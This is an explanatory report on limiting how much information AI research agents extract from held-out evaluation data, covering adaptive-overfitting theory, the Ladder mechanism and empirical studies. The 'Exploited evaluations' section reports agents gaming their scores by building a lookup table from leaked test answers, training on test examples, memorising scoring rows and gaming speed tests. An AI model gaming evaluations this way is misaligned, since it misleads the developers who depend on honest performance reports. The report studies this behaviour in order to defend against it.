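# Coarse scores, added noise and query budgets for AI research agents' access to held-out data

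## What a held-out score measures and how repeated queries wear it out

Held-out data are labelled examples that a machine learning developer keeps out of training to measure how well a trained model handles new cases. The textbook rule is to use them sparingly, but this is hard with research agents, which are AI systems that propose, run and evaluate machine learning experiments in a loop without a person at each step. An agent may check hundreds of models in a row against the same held-out examples. Each check gives it a little information about those particular examples, and over a long search the scores can become less accurate estimates of performance on new cases. To limit that information, whoever operates the held-out data can report a score only after a clear improvement, add random noise to the scores, or cap the number of scores the agent may request. Most of the theory comes from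 adaptive data analysis, a field that took shape around 2015 and studies what happens when an analyst chooses each question based on earlier answers.

### The agent's loop and its data

AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a very simple example of the loop. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the agent edits a training script, runs an experiment with a time limit (five minutes on one graphics processor, for example), and reads a score on held-out data. It commits the change if the score improved, rolls it back if the score got worse, and repeats the process indefinitely. At five minutes per experiment, one processor can run up to 288 experiments a day.

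*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) uses the same rule, which it calls "commit-or-discard". Its agent compares each new result with the current champion and keeps the champion if the change loses. The agent also records the result of every experiment in a research log, which it must read at the start of each session. A score from the first session can therefore influence a choice made many sessions later, even though the language model keeps no memory between sessions.

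Such a search involves up to three kinds of data. The agent has full access to the training data and fits its models to them. It cannot see the queried holdout, which many papers call the validation set, but it can request scores on it during the search. The agent gets no feedback from the sealed test set, which some papers confusingly call "the holdout", until the search has ended. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran agents on eight such tasks. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they used 50,000 images for training, 5,000 for the queried holdout and 5,000 for the sealed test set. In the main experiments, the agent's workspace held no images from the queried holdout or the sealed test set. The agent could only submit a model to an evaluation program and read the program's output.

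Not every system keeps all three apart. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), where coding agents build medical models for clinicians, a separate instruction file allows test-set predictions only after the last loop, so the test set is sealed. The loop in *MAGNET* (2026), a system that generates specialised models, uses a single evaluation set to find a model's failures, choose among candidates and decide when to stop. The paper warns of the danger and recommends a separate test set for the final report, but acknowledges that small proprietary datasets may not have enough data for one.

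### What one score is worth

A loss function compares the answer a model h gives for an input x with the correct label y and returns a number between 0 and 1. For classification, the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, distinguish the true loss from the empirical loss. The true loss R(h) is the expected loss on a new example from the same source as the data. The empirical loss R_S(h) is the average loss over the n examples in the holdout S. The developer cares about the true loss, but the agent sees only the empirical loss. The difference between the two is the overfitting gap.

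For a model that owes nothing to the holdout, the gap is a matter of luck in drawing the sample, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how bad the luck can be:

Pr{ |R_S(h) − R(h)| > ε } ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε shows that the error is at most √(ln(2/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 5,000 and δ = 5%, this bound is 1.9 percentage points, so a model that classifies 90% of the holdout correctly has a true accuracy between about 88% and 92%. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1, so its bound is looser than necessary for very good or very bad classifiers. Bertran and colleagues use a tighter version that roughly halves the interval at accuracies near 94%. With either version, halving the error bound takes four times as many examples.

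Now let there be k models instead of one, with all k chosen before anyone looks at the holdout. The probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is no larger than the sum of the k separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and it gives

Pr{ some score is off by more than ε } ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²)

so that all k scores are accurate to within √(ln(2k/δ)/2n) at once. The number of models enters only through its logarithm. On 5,000 examples, 100 models raise the error from 1.9 points to 2.9, 1,000 models to 3.3, and a million to 4.2. The same arithmetic in terms of data is just as generous: accuracy to within 2 points takes about 4,600 examples for one model and about 13,200 for a thousand. If that were the whole story, nobody would need to ration an agent's access to anything.

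### Why the bound fails in a search

The calculation assumes that each model was chosen independently of the holdout images. A research agent breaks that assumption with its second experiment. Suppose two learning rates are equally good, but one scores half a point higher because the holdout by chance contains a few more images that suit it. The agent keeps that learning rate and builds on it. Its next model is then based on a chance result from these 5,000 images, and scoring it on the same images counts that chance result as evidence again.

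According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), a model and its holdout set become dependent on each other once a team modifies the model based on an earlier score. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that once information from a test set has reached the modeller, that set "can never be a true test set again in the strictest sense". An adaptive query is a request for a score on a model chosen using earlier scores, and nearly every query in a keep-or-revert loop is adaptive.

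To repair the bound, k would have to count every model the agent could have trained, not only the ones it did train. If the holdout had been a slightly different sample, some scores would have been different, and the agent would have gone on to train other models. The union bound has to cover those models too, because the agent's choice of which models to train depended on the holdout data. Even if the agent trained only 100 models, k may therefore be enormous.

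Using a fresh sample for every query would restore the simple guarantee. However, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that the amount of data needed would then grow in proportion to the number of queries, whereas for queries fixed in advance it grows only with the logarithm of that number. In the example above, a thousand scores accurate to 2 points would take about 13 million examples instead of 13,200.

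### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt show how large the gap can become, using a procedure that involves no machine learning. Suppose a holdout has 5,000 examples with two possible labels, and the true labels are coin flips, so every model's true accuracy is 50%. The attacker can make 1,000 queries.

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random labels. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but its score on the holdout varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.7 percentage points.
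2. Keep the lists that scored better than 50%, about 500 of them, and throw the others away. The average score of the lists that remain is about 50.6%.
3. For each example, take a majority vote among the 500 remaining lists, and submit the result as the final model.

Information leaks in the second step. A list that survived matches the true label of any given holdout example with probability 50.6% instead of 50%. That edge is useless by itself, but it adds up over 500 votes. On a typical example, the correct label leads by about six votes on average, with random swings of about 22, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. The final model therefore scores about 60% on the queried holdout but 50% on new data.

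The same comparison gives the general rate. With k queries, the expected lead grows in proportion to k/√n and the random swings in proportion to √k. Their ratio is √(k/n), and a normal approximation puts the apparent gain at roughly 0.22·√(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the attack achieves a gain of order √(k/n) with probability at least 2/3, even if every score is wrong by as much as 1/√n. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded its public scores to five decimal places, which by this result offers no protection for any holdout of fewer than ten billion examples. In a simulation with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them behind the public leaderboard, the attack's leaderboard score kept improving while its score on the other 8,000 stayed at chance. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's proposed replacement for Kaggle's mechanism, showed only a small bias under a version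 of the attack tailored to it.

Only the last of the 1,001 submissions is adaptive. The attacker could have written down the other 1,000, which are random lists, before the first query, so the union bound holds for them, and their scores are all within 3.3 points of the truth. The last submission combines them, and its score is off by 10 points. Dwork and colleagues observe more generally that a single round of adaptivity is enough to make the ordinary average an unreliable estimate.

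An agent that cannot see the holdout examples could still do this by submitting functions that assign each input an arbitrary but repeatable label. An agent probably wouldn't arrive at that by accident, but milder versions of the attack are ordinary practice. A developer who trains many variants of a model, drops those below the baseline and averages the predictions of the rest follows the same three steps, but with variants that have some real predictive skill. Dwork and colleagues give an example that looks even more innocent. An analyst has n records with d numerical attributes, all pure noise, and wants a weighted sum of the attributes whose average is high. The analyst asks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, then adds the attributes up with those signs and equal weights. Every weighting has a true average of zero, but the analyst's has an apparent average of √(2d/πn),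 which is 0.36 for 1,000 attributes and 5,000 records. This apparent average grows at the same square-root rate as the gain from the boosting attack.

The rate of √(k/n) applies to problems with two labels. With m classes the attacker has more wrong answers to rule out for each example, and Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the worst possible bias is then smaller, at most the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how the worst case depends on k, n and m. The first result gives limited reassurance about research agents because it assumes an attacker with no idea which label is correct, and an agent that already has a good classifier has narrowed the candidates to a few per image.

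### Counting transcripts

The attack shows that the number of models trained is the wrong thing to count. A better quantity is the number of different things the agent could have learned. Call the full sequence of answers the agent receives from the queried holdout the transcript, and suppose that the rules of access allow at most N different transcripts. If the final model depends on the holdout only through the transcript, then with probability at least 1 − δ its overfitting gap is no larger than

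√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

This is the earlier Hoeffding and union bound with N in place of k. To prove it, we fix the training data and the agent's random seeds, so that the agent's behaviour depends only on the answers it receives. Each of the N possible transcripts then determines a final model, whatever the holdout contains. This gives a list of at most N models that does not depend on the holdout, so the union bound for models fixed in advance applies to the whole list. The probability that any model on the list has a gap above ε is therefore at most 2N exp(−2nε²). The real search's final model is always on the list, so the bound covers it too. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the result.

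Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved the principle for any kind of failure, not only a wrong score. If a bad event has probability at most β for every fixed transcript, it has probability at most N·β for the transcript that occurs, where N is the number of possible transcripts. They also show that *k* successive answers with *a* possible values each allow *aᵏ* transcripts, so ln N = *k*·ln *a*. The squared error therefore grows in proportion to the number of queries, whereas for models fixed in advance it grows with the logarithm of that number.

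For a holdout of 5,000 examples and δ = 5%, the formula gives these limits on the gap, in percentage points:

| Answer to each query | Possible values | After 50 queries | After 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 5,001 | 21 | 65 |
| Accuracy rounded to a whole percentage point | 101 | 15 | 48 |
| One bit (yes or no) | 2 | 6 | 19 |

These guarantees hold against every possible agent, including one that only attacks the holdout, and they do not predict what an ordinary search will do. A limit of 65 points is too loose to be useful. But the formula cannot be tightened much for one-bit answers. The boosting attack uses only one bit of each score, whether it was above or below 50%. For 1,000 such answers, the formula allows a gap of 26 points, and the attack reaches about 10. Both gaps grow as √(k/n), so no guarantee that covers all agents could improve on the formula in the one-bit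 case by more than a constant factor.

The theorem applies only if the holdout reaches the model solely through the transcript. It does not cover an agent that can open the holdout files, or a language model that saw the holdout during its own training. Bertran and colleagues discuss the second possibility for their experiments and cannot fully exclude it. The theorem does cover richer feedback, but a single detailed answer can make the bound too loose to be useful. *MAGNET*'s loop analyses a model's errors on the evaluation set. If such an analysis lists which examples the model got wrong, that one answer has 2ⁿ possible values, and the formula permits a gap of 59 points after a single query, however large the holdout. With two classes, a gap that large can occur, because anyone who knows a model's predictions and which of them were wrong knows every label. The limits on access must also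 be set before the search begins. If an operator reads the transcript first and then picks the limits that would have made N small, the count is invalid.

The gap depends on the rules of access through ln N, so one way to keep it small is to let each answer take fewer values. Only the logarithm of that number counts, so moderate rounding achieves little. Going from 5,001 possible values to 101 lowers the limit after 50 queries from 21 points to 15. Restricting each answer to a yes or a no gives a larger drop.

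Another is to give fewer answers, or fewer answers that the operator could not have predicted. If nearly every answer is "no improvement", the transcript can be reduced to a short list of the queries that got a different answer. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether each model beat the best so far, and they stopped the search after 50 queries or seven improvements, whichever came first. The first model always counts as an improvement, so about 14 million possible transcripts end with a seventh improvement, compared with about 10¹⁵ for 50 unrestricted bits. With 5,000 examples, their guarantee is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, and it covers all the improvements at once.

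The remaining option is to make the answers partly random. Enough noise weakens the holdout's influence on the transcript, though it need not reduce the number of possible transcripts, since a noisy score can take as many values as an exact one. The proof needs the factor N only because the holdout might determine the transcript completely, and so might select the very one that leads to a misleading model. Dwork and colleagues show that if no transcript is ever more than c times as likely given the actual holdout as it is on average over holdouts, then c can replace N in the formula, however many transcripts there are. Differential privacy, a technique for hiding the influence of any single record on a published result, is one way to keep c small.

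## How much research agents overfit when they see full scores

The boosting attack shows how much a determined attacker could overfit a queried holdout. People searching in the ordinary way have overfit far less. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Contestants submit predictions for a whole test set without knowing which examples are in its public part and which are in its private part. Kaggle shows the public scores during the competition and picks the winner by private score. The public part is therefore a queried holdout and the private part a sealed test set, so the difference between the two scores estimates the overfitting gap.

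In most competitions the two scores nearly agreed, in line with an earlier study that collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gap was typically no more than about one percentage point of accuracy. The Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, for example, received 24,532 submissions on 59,657 public examples, and the public scores of its top submissions were about a point too high. With that many queries and examples, the boosting attack would gain about 14 points on a two-label problem.

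The few competitions with larger gaps had other problems. One organiser had not split the data at random, one test set held brain recordings from only seven people, and another had 90 examples in its public part. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found faint signs of overfitting in Kaggle competitions. It calculated how often a random split of the test data would produce a gap between public and private scores as large as the one observed. In three of the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, made before the teams had any feedback. However, the calculation also counts gaps where the private score was higher, and on a very large test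 set even a tiny gap is larger than chance would produce.

### Why agents may differ from Kaggle contestants

The busiest of these competitions received about 35,000 submissions. If each experiment takes five minutes, an agent on a single processor would reach that number in four months, and a group of agents on 100 processors in 30 hours. The Kaggle submissions also came from many separate teams, each reacting mostly to its own scores, whereas a research agent can base every new model on all its earlier scores.

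Contestants also knew that the private scores would decide the prize, which gave them a reason to distrust small public gains. An agent told to improve a score has no such reason unless there is one in its prompt. Finally, Kaggle's server computed the scores, whereas many research agents write and run the evaluation code themselves.

None of this proves that agents overfit more than people do. Agents mostly use the same standard methods, which may be just as hard to overfit when an agent applies them.

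### Three causes of a misleading score

A winning model's score can be misleading because the model was selected using noisy scores, was adapted to the holdout, or exploits a flaw in the evaluation.

Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the winner's score even if the developer never uses the scores to change the models. Suppose 100 models are all 90% accurate and a developer scores each of them once on 5,000 examples. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If the errors in these scores are independent, the best score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. With 1,000 models it will be about 1.4 points too high, and with 100 models scored on only 500 examples, about 3.4. The effect is smaller for similar models, because their errors are correlated. When models differ in accuracy, the developer may also pick a lucky model over a better one.

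Adaptation occurs when earlier scores shape later models, so that the models gradually fit the particular examples in the holdout. The boosting attack is an extreme case. Its error grows as √(k/n), much faster than the error from selection alone, which grows roughly as √(ln k / n).

Exploitation means that a model gets a high score through a flaw in the evaluation, such as a bug in the scoring code or test answers that the agent can find. It takes only one query, and a larger holdout doesn't limit it.

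### The gap in Meta's first agents

The best-known evidence that agents overfit comes from *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), in which Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta ran several agents on 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark for machine learning agents. Each agent had 24 hours per competition. Its code computed a validation score by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth, and averaging the five results. A language model then extracted the score from the program's output.

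One of the agents, AIDE, always builds on the highest-scoring model so far. The share of its runs good enough for a Kaggle medal kept rising throughout the 24 hours when measured by validation scores, but on the test set it levelled off and then fell slightly. The paper attributed the difference to overfitting.

To see where the loss arose, Toledo and colleagues let the system use the test scores at different stages. Using them only to choose the final model from those the search had already produced raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Using them to guide the search as well brought the total gain to 9.4 and 12.4 points for two agents that explored widely, and to 15 and 16.6 points for two greedy ones. A better final choice closed the whole gap for the exploring agents and more than 60% of it for the greedy ones.

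In most cases, then, the search had found a good model, but that model did not have the best validation score. That looks more like selection among noisy results than adaptation, which would have misdirected the search itself. In support of this reading, the medal rate rose by about 10 points when the system could submit the three models with the best validation scores and keep the best test result, so the validation scores were informative but too noisy to identify the best model. The gains from using test scores somewhat overstate what better validation could achieve, since the model with the highest test score usually owes part of that score to luck.

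### AIRA2's test of the overfitting explanation

In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, March 2026), many of the same researchers suspected that inconsistent scoring had caused the apparent overfitting. Each agent had chosen its own data splits and written its own scoring code, so a model could rank first because of an easy split or a bug.

Scoring models on different splits adds noise even when the code is correct. If two models, each 90% accurate, are scored on separate samples of 5,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If they are scored on the same 5,000 examples, much of that noise cancels out because the hard cases are the same for both. If exactly one of the models is right on 4% of the examples, the standard deviation is about 0.3 points.

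AIRA2 replaces self-reported scores with a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search, the operator divides the labelled data at random into three parts and keeps the same division for every run:

- 80% is training data, which the agents can see in full.
- 10% is a search set. A separate program scores each model on it and returns only the score. This is the queried holdout.
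- 10% is a selection set, which the system uses only after the search has ended, to choose the final model.

AIRA2 keeps the competition's own test set out of the search and uses it to measure the result. This procedure leaves AIRA2 without a fifth of the training data that rival systems can use.

The researchers ran AIRA2 on 30 Kaggle competitions for 72 hours with eight graphics processors, three times per competition. They measured percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entries that the agent's model beat. With Hidden Consistent Evaluation, the average was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. With self-reported scores, it was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. The paper's text gives the differences between the two methods as 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these averages imply. The standard errors are about 4 points, so the results show that the agents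 with self-reported scores stopped improving, but not that they got worse.

This comparison changes several things at once: who computes the score, whether the split is fixed, whether the agent can see the labels, and which data decide the final choice. A second comparison changes only the last of these. When the final model was chosen by its search-set score, test performance kept improving as the search went on, and choosing by score on the untouched selection set did only marginally better. The remaining gap to a perfect final choice, made with the test scores, was about 4 percentile points. If the agents had adapted to the search set, the models with the best search-set scores should have become worse choices during the search, and the selection set should have had a larger advantage.

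Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise caused the earlier degradation.

The case is strong for searches of this length, but the comparison tests whether the search set still picks good models and does not measure the overfitting gap. Search-set scores could be too high by the same amount for all the leading models without changing which one wins. The searches were also fairly short. The paper estimates that an agent running one experiment at a time completes at most about 20 a day on compute-heavy tasks, so eight processors would produce about 480 scores in three days. It also warns that true overfitting may appear as agents get more computing power.

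### An agent that rewrites itself

Adaptation to held-out data could also occur when a system uses benchmark scores to improve the research agent itself. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues tested such a system in September 2026 in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. An outer agent proposes a rewrite of a research agent's code. The rewritten agent works on a fixed set of tasks, and its grade is its average score on data it cannot see. The system keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. The outer agent sees all earlier grades, so the private data behind them serve as a holdout set that it queries with each rewrite.

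The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, raising the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The researchers then ran the original agent and two of its successors on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The table gives average scores with standard errors, and higher is better throughout.

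| Outside benchmark | Original agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-bench (Kaggle tasks) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (research code, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

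Both successors beat the original agent on all four outside benchmarks, so the rise in the grade was not just overfitting. Between steps 47 and 85, the system accepted two more rewrites because they had higher grades, but performance clearly improved further only on ALE-Bench. The later increases in the grade may have been partly luck. They may also reflect real gains in skills that the outside benchmarks do not test, such as improving other agents' prompts and control code, one of the three kinds of task used to compute the grade.

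Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a rewrite accepted because of a lucky score can derail the search, since all later rewrites build on it. The agent from step 85 contains a rule against choosing models with lucky high scores. The rule subtracts a penalty based on how far a model's score is from the median of the top candidates. This never changed a choice, because the penalty leaves the candidates in the same order.

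### Exploited evaluations

The largest errors in these studies came from faulty or leaky evaluations. In one Kaggle task that Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe, an agent's code stored the correct answers as text but configured the scoring function for numbers. The function then returned a loss of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that relied on this score would have kept an unremarkable model as its best and never replaced it.

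External scoring prevents that kind of bug, but it cannot stop an agent from using answers that are available elsewhere. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench, a set of recent machine learning research problems. The researchers audited the code and found problems in five of the 11. On a financial question-answering task, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table, which scored 1.0 against a previous record of 0.78. On another task, it had trained on the test examples. The other three cases were milder and involved pretrained models that had probably seen the test problems or had learned a nearly identical task.

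Agents differ in how readily they overfit. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran two frontier agents in the same unsupervised loop on a task with recordings of Quran recitation. One kept to general solutions even when they scored worse, while the other memorised the rows that determined its score, and each behaved the same way in all its runs. Instructions also matter. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the queried holdout and told them to maximise their score on it by any means, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on it than on sealed data.

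Optimising for a score does not always make agents game it more often. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, then checked whether the programs were still faster inside real training jobs. The original agent had gamed the speed test in about 21 of 38 cases (55%), compared with about 12 of 38 (32%) for the agent from step 85.

### What rationing can address

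Rationing reduces adaptation by limiting the information that passes from the holdout to the agent's later choices. So far, though, adaptation has been hard to detect in agents that receive full scores from a fixed, external evaluation. The case for rationing therefore depends mainly on longer searches, smaller holdouts and the need for a guarantee, and less on measured damage.

Rationing access to scores only partly helps with the problem of selecting among noisy results. If a new model must win by a clear margin, the search is less likely to build on a small lucky gain. But coarsening a score does not make the underlying measurement more precise, and adding noise makes the score less precise. Scoring every model on the same examples, using a larger holdout and choosing the final model on separate data address the problem more directly.

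Rationing does not protect against exploitation. The agent with the lookup table would have gotten its perfect score with a single query. A rule that reports only improvements could even make a scoring bug more harmful. If the bug produced a false loss of 0.0, no legitimate model could beat that record, and the agent would see "no improvement" for the rest of the search.

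## Reporting a score only after a clear improvement: the Ladder mechanism

A research agent that keeps a change only when it beats the current best needs a reliable score for the best model so far, but not an accurate score for every failed experiment. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder around this weaker requirement. The mechanism, a form of thresholded release, reports a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score.

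### Leaderboard error

Suppose an agent submits k models f₁, …, f_k, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and the mechanism replies with the losses R₁, …, R_k. The leaderboard error is

max_{t ≤ k} | min_{i ≤ t} R(f_i) − R_t |

The term inside the absolute value bars is the difference between the loss reported after submission t and the true loss of the best model submitted up to then. The leaderboard error is the largest absolute difference at any point in the search. A mechanism can therefore withhold the score of a model that doesn't beat the earlier ones without increasing the leaderboard error.

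This relaxation avoids a limit proved in earlier work. Blum and Hardt explain that, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, no computationally efficient mechanism can stay accurate on many more than n² adaptive queries. The limit applies to mechanisms that must score every model accurately, which low leaderboard error does not require.

### The algorithm

The operator chooses a step size η before the search and sets R₀ to infinity. For each submission f_t, the Ladder does the following:

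1. Compute the empirical loss R_S(f_t) on the queried holdout.
2. If R_S(f_t) < R_{t−1} − η, set R_t to R_S(f_t), rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, set R_t to R_{t−1}.
4. Report R_t.

Here is a run on six submissions with η = 0.01, or one percentage point. The agent sees only the last column.

| Submission | Loss on the holdout | Loss needed for a new report | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
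| 1 | 0.2437 | any | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.2381 | below 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.2268 | below 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.2310 | below 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.2205 | below 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.2142 | below 0.22 | 0.21 |

Submission 5 was 0.63 points better than submission 3, and submission 4 was 0.42 points worse, but the agent gets the same answer for both and has no reason to keep either. The Ladder therefore keeps the agent from building on submission 5 if its gain was luck, but the agent loses an improvement if the gain was real.

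The hurdle also varies because the Ladder compares new models with the rounded record. Submission 5 needed to beat submission 3 by 0.68 points. After submission 6, the next model needs a loss below 0.20, which is 1.42 points better than the unrounded record on the holdout. In general, the hurdle is between half a step and one and a half steps.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, noticed that the separate margin in step 2 is redundant. The mechanism can just report the best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Because of the rounding, a new model changes the reported score only if it beats that score by at least η/2. In the example, this simpler version would have reported 0.22 for submission 5 and the same losses as the original Ladder for the other submissions.

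### Proof of the guarantee

The transcript in the example is 0.24, 0.24, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23, 0.21. A shorter description would be "0.24 at submission 1, 0.23 at submission 3, 0.21 at submission 6", since every other answer repeats the one before. Each new report lowers the figure by at least η, and losses lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/η new reports however long the search lasts. Each takes about log₂ k bits to record its position and log₂(1/η) bits to record its value. Adding these up with some allowance for rounding, Blum and Hardt find that there are at most 2^B transcripts, where

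B = (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η)

The probability that at least one model the agent could submit has an empirical loss more than ε from its true loss is at most 2 · 2^B · exp(−2nε²), by the general argument about transcripts. If none does, the lowest empirical loss is within ε of the lowest true loss. The reported figure is always within η of the lowest empirical loss, so the leaderboard error is then at most ε + η.

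A smaller step size makes the report more precise but allows more transcripts. Ignoring constants, ε is about √(log(kn)/(ηn)). Setting this equal to η gives η³ ≈ log(kn)/n, so the best choice of step size gives an error of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of queries, k, appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the error of a leaderboard that reports every score can grow as √k. But halving the Ladder's error takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times for an ordinary average. By Zheng's rule of thumb, a leaderboard needs about 1,000 examples for a precision of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. These estimates assume that each agent has one Ladder and cannot open a second account.

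No mechanism can achieve an error below order √(log k/n), even if the agent chooses all its models in advance. To prove this, Blum and Hardt consider k models that all have a true loss of 50%, except for one that is slightly better. A mechanism with a small leaderboard error must lower the loss it reports when the agent submits the better model. But among k useless models, the luckiest will look better than 50% by about √(log k/n), so the mechanism cannot distinguish a real advantage smaller than that from luck.

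### How loose the worst case is

With a holdout of 50,000 examples, a step size of 0.02 and 1,000 queries, B is 52 × 17.6, or about 916 bits. For a bound that holds with 95% probability, the formula gives ε = 8.0 percentage points. Blum and Hardt's theorem as stated gives 9.6 because its last step is slightly looser. Adding η gives a limit on the leaderboard error of between 10 and 12 points.

Counting the possible sequences of answers more precisely roughly halves ε. The reported loss can only stay the same or fall, and with this step size it has 51 possible values. That allows about 10⁸⁶ sequences of 1,000 answers, compared with 2⁹¹⁶ (about 10²⁷⁶) in the looser count. With the smaller number, ε falls to 4.5 points and the limit on the leaderboard error falls to 6.5.

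Even that is a weak guarantee for so much data. For 1,000 models chosen in advance, all the scores would be accurate to within 1 point. The boosting attack with 1,000 exact scores would gain only about 3 points on a two-label holdout of this size, so the Ladder's guarantee allows a larger error than the best-known attack could cause with no protection. But the guarantee also covers every other strategy, including ones nobody has thought of.

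### Rounding scores and withholding them

Kaggle's public leaderboard rounded its scores but reported one for every submission. The Ladder also rounds, but most of its protection comes from withholding scores. The table below separates the effects of rounding and withholding by applying the transcript count to 1,000 queries on 50,000 examples. It shows the largest overfitting gap, in percentage points, possible under each policy with 95% probability.

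| Precision of a reported score | Report every score | Report only improvements of more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 33 | 8 |
| Rounded to 2 points | 20 | 4.5 |

Reporting a score only after a clear improvement reveals less to the agent than rounding every score. If scores are only rounded, each of the 1,000 answers can still take any of 51 values, regardless of earlier answers. The Ladder mechanism gives the agent at most about 50 new values and returns "no change" for all other queries.

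Rounding to 2 points does not stop the boosting attack if the attacker already knows the labels of some easy examples. Random labels on 50,000 examples nearly always score between 49% and 51%, which rounds to 50%. But the attacker can get a few of the easy examples right and raise the expected score to exactly 51%. Luck on the remaining examples then decides whether the mechanism reports 50% or 52%, so each query again reveals about one bit. The same trick works only briefly against the Ladder. Once a submission gets a better score, the record rises by a step, and the attacker must get another 2% of the examples right to reach the next boundary. The attack therefore ends after at most about 1/η improvements.

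Zheng tried a version of the boosting attack on 1,000 examples. When the leaderboard reported every score, 1,000 submissions raised the attacker's accuracy from 50% to about 80%, but the Ladder resisted the same attack.

### The parameter-free Ladder

A fixed step size is hard to choose. A step of 2 points may suit the start of a search, when agents find large gains, but would hide nearly all later gains. Blum and Hardt therefore also propose a version that calculates the step from the data. For each holdout example, it takes the difference between the new model's loss and the record holder's loss. If s is the standard deviation of these n differences, the new model must beat the record by more than s/√n, which is one standard error of the average difference. If it does, the mechanism reports its loss to the nearest 1/n.

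This is a paired test, so errors that the two models share cancel out. For two equally accurate models and a holdout of 5,000 examples, the step is 0.28 percentage points if exactly one model is right on 4% of the examples, and 0.14 points if exactly one is right on 1%. The step therefore shrinks as the agent moves from large changes to fine adjustments.

Blum and Hardt describe this as a significance test at roughly the 0.15 level, so a model no better than the record would pass about 15% of the time. They call their use of the test "primarily heuristic". The calculation assumes that the new model does not depend on the holdout, which is false once the agent has seen a score. The mechanism also repeats the test for each submission without correcting for the number of tests. The proof for the ordinary Ladder doesn't apply, because without a minimum step the number of improvements can far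 exceed 1/η.

Zheng found an attack that exploits the missing minimum. The attacker first submits a list of labels, half 1s and half 0s, then swaps a 1 with a 0 in each later submission. If the swap corrects two mistakes, the loss falls by 2/n. This is more than the step, which is √2/n because the two lists differ on only two examples, so the mechanism reports the improvement. The attacker keeps the swap and tries another pair. At first, about a quarter of swaps succeed, so the attacker can correct the labels two at a time, using about four queries per pair. Correcting one label at a time would fail, because the gain and the step would both be 1/n. An operator could block this attack by requiring a fixed minimum improvement in addition to the paired test, which would also restore the limit on the number of improvements.

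A stricter test has the same statistical problem. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), small language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and a program used a small set of test questions to decide whether to keep each rewrite. One rule in the study was McNemar's test, which compares two versions' right and wrong answers on the same questions. Hu and Tang point out that its stated error rate holds for one fixed candidate on fresh questions. Their loop picked the best of four rewrites before testing it and reused the same questions in every round, and either practice invalidates the error rate.

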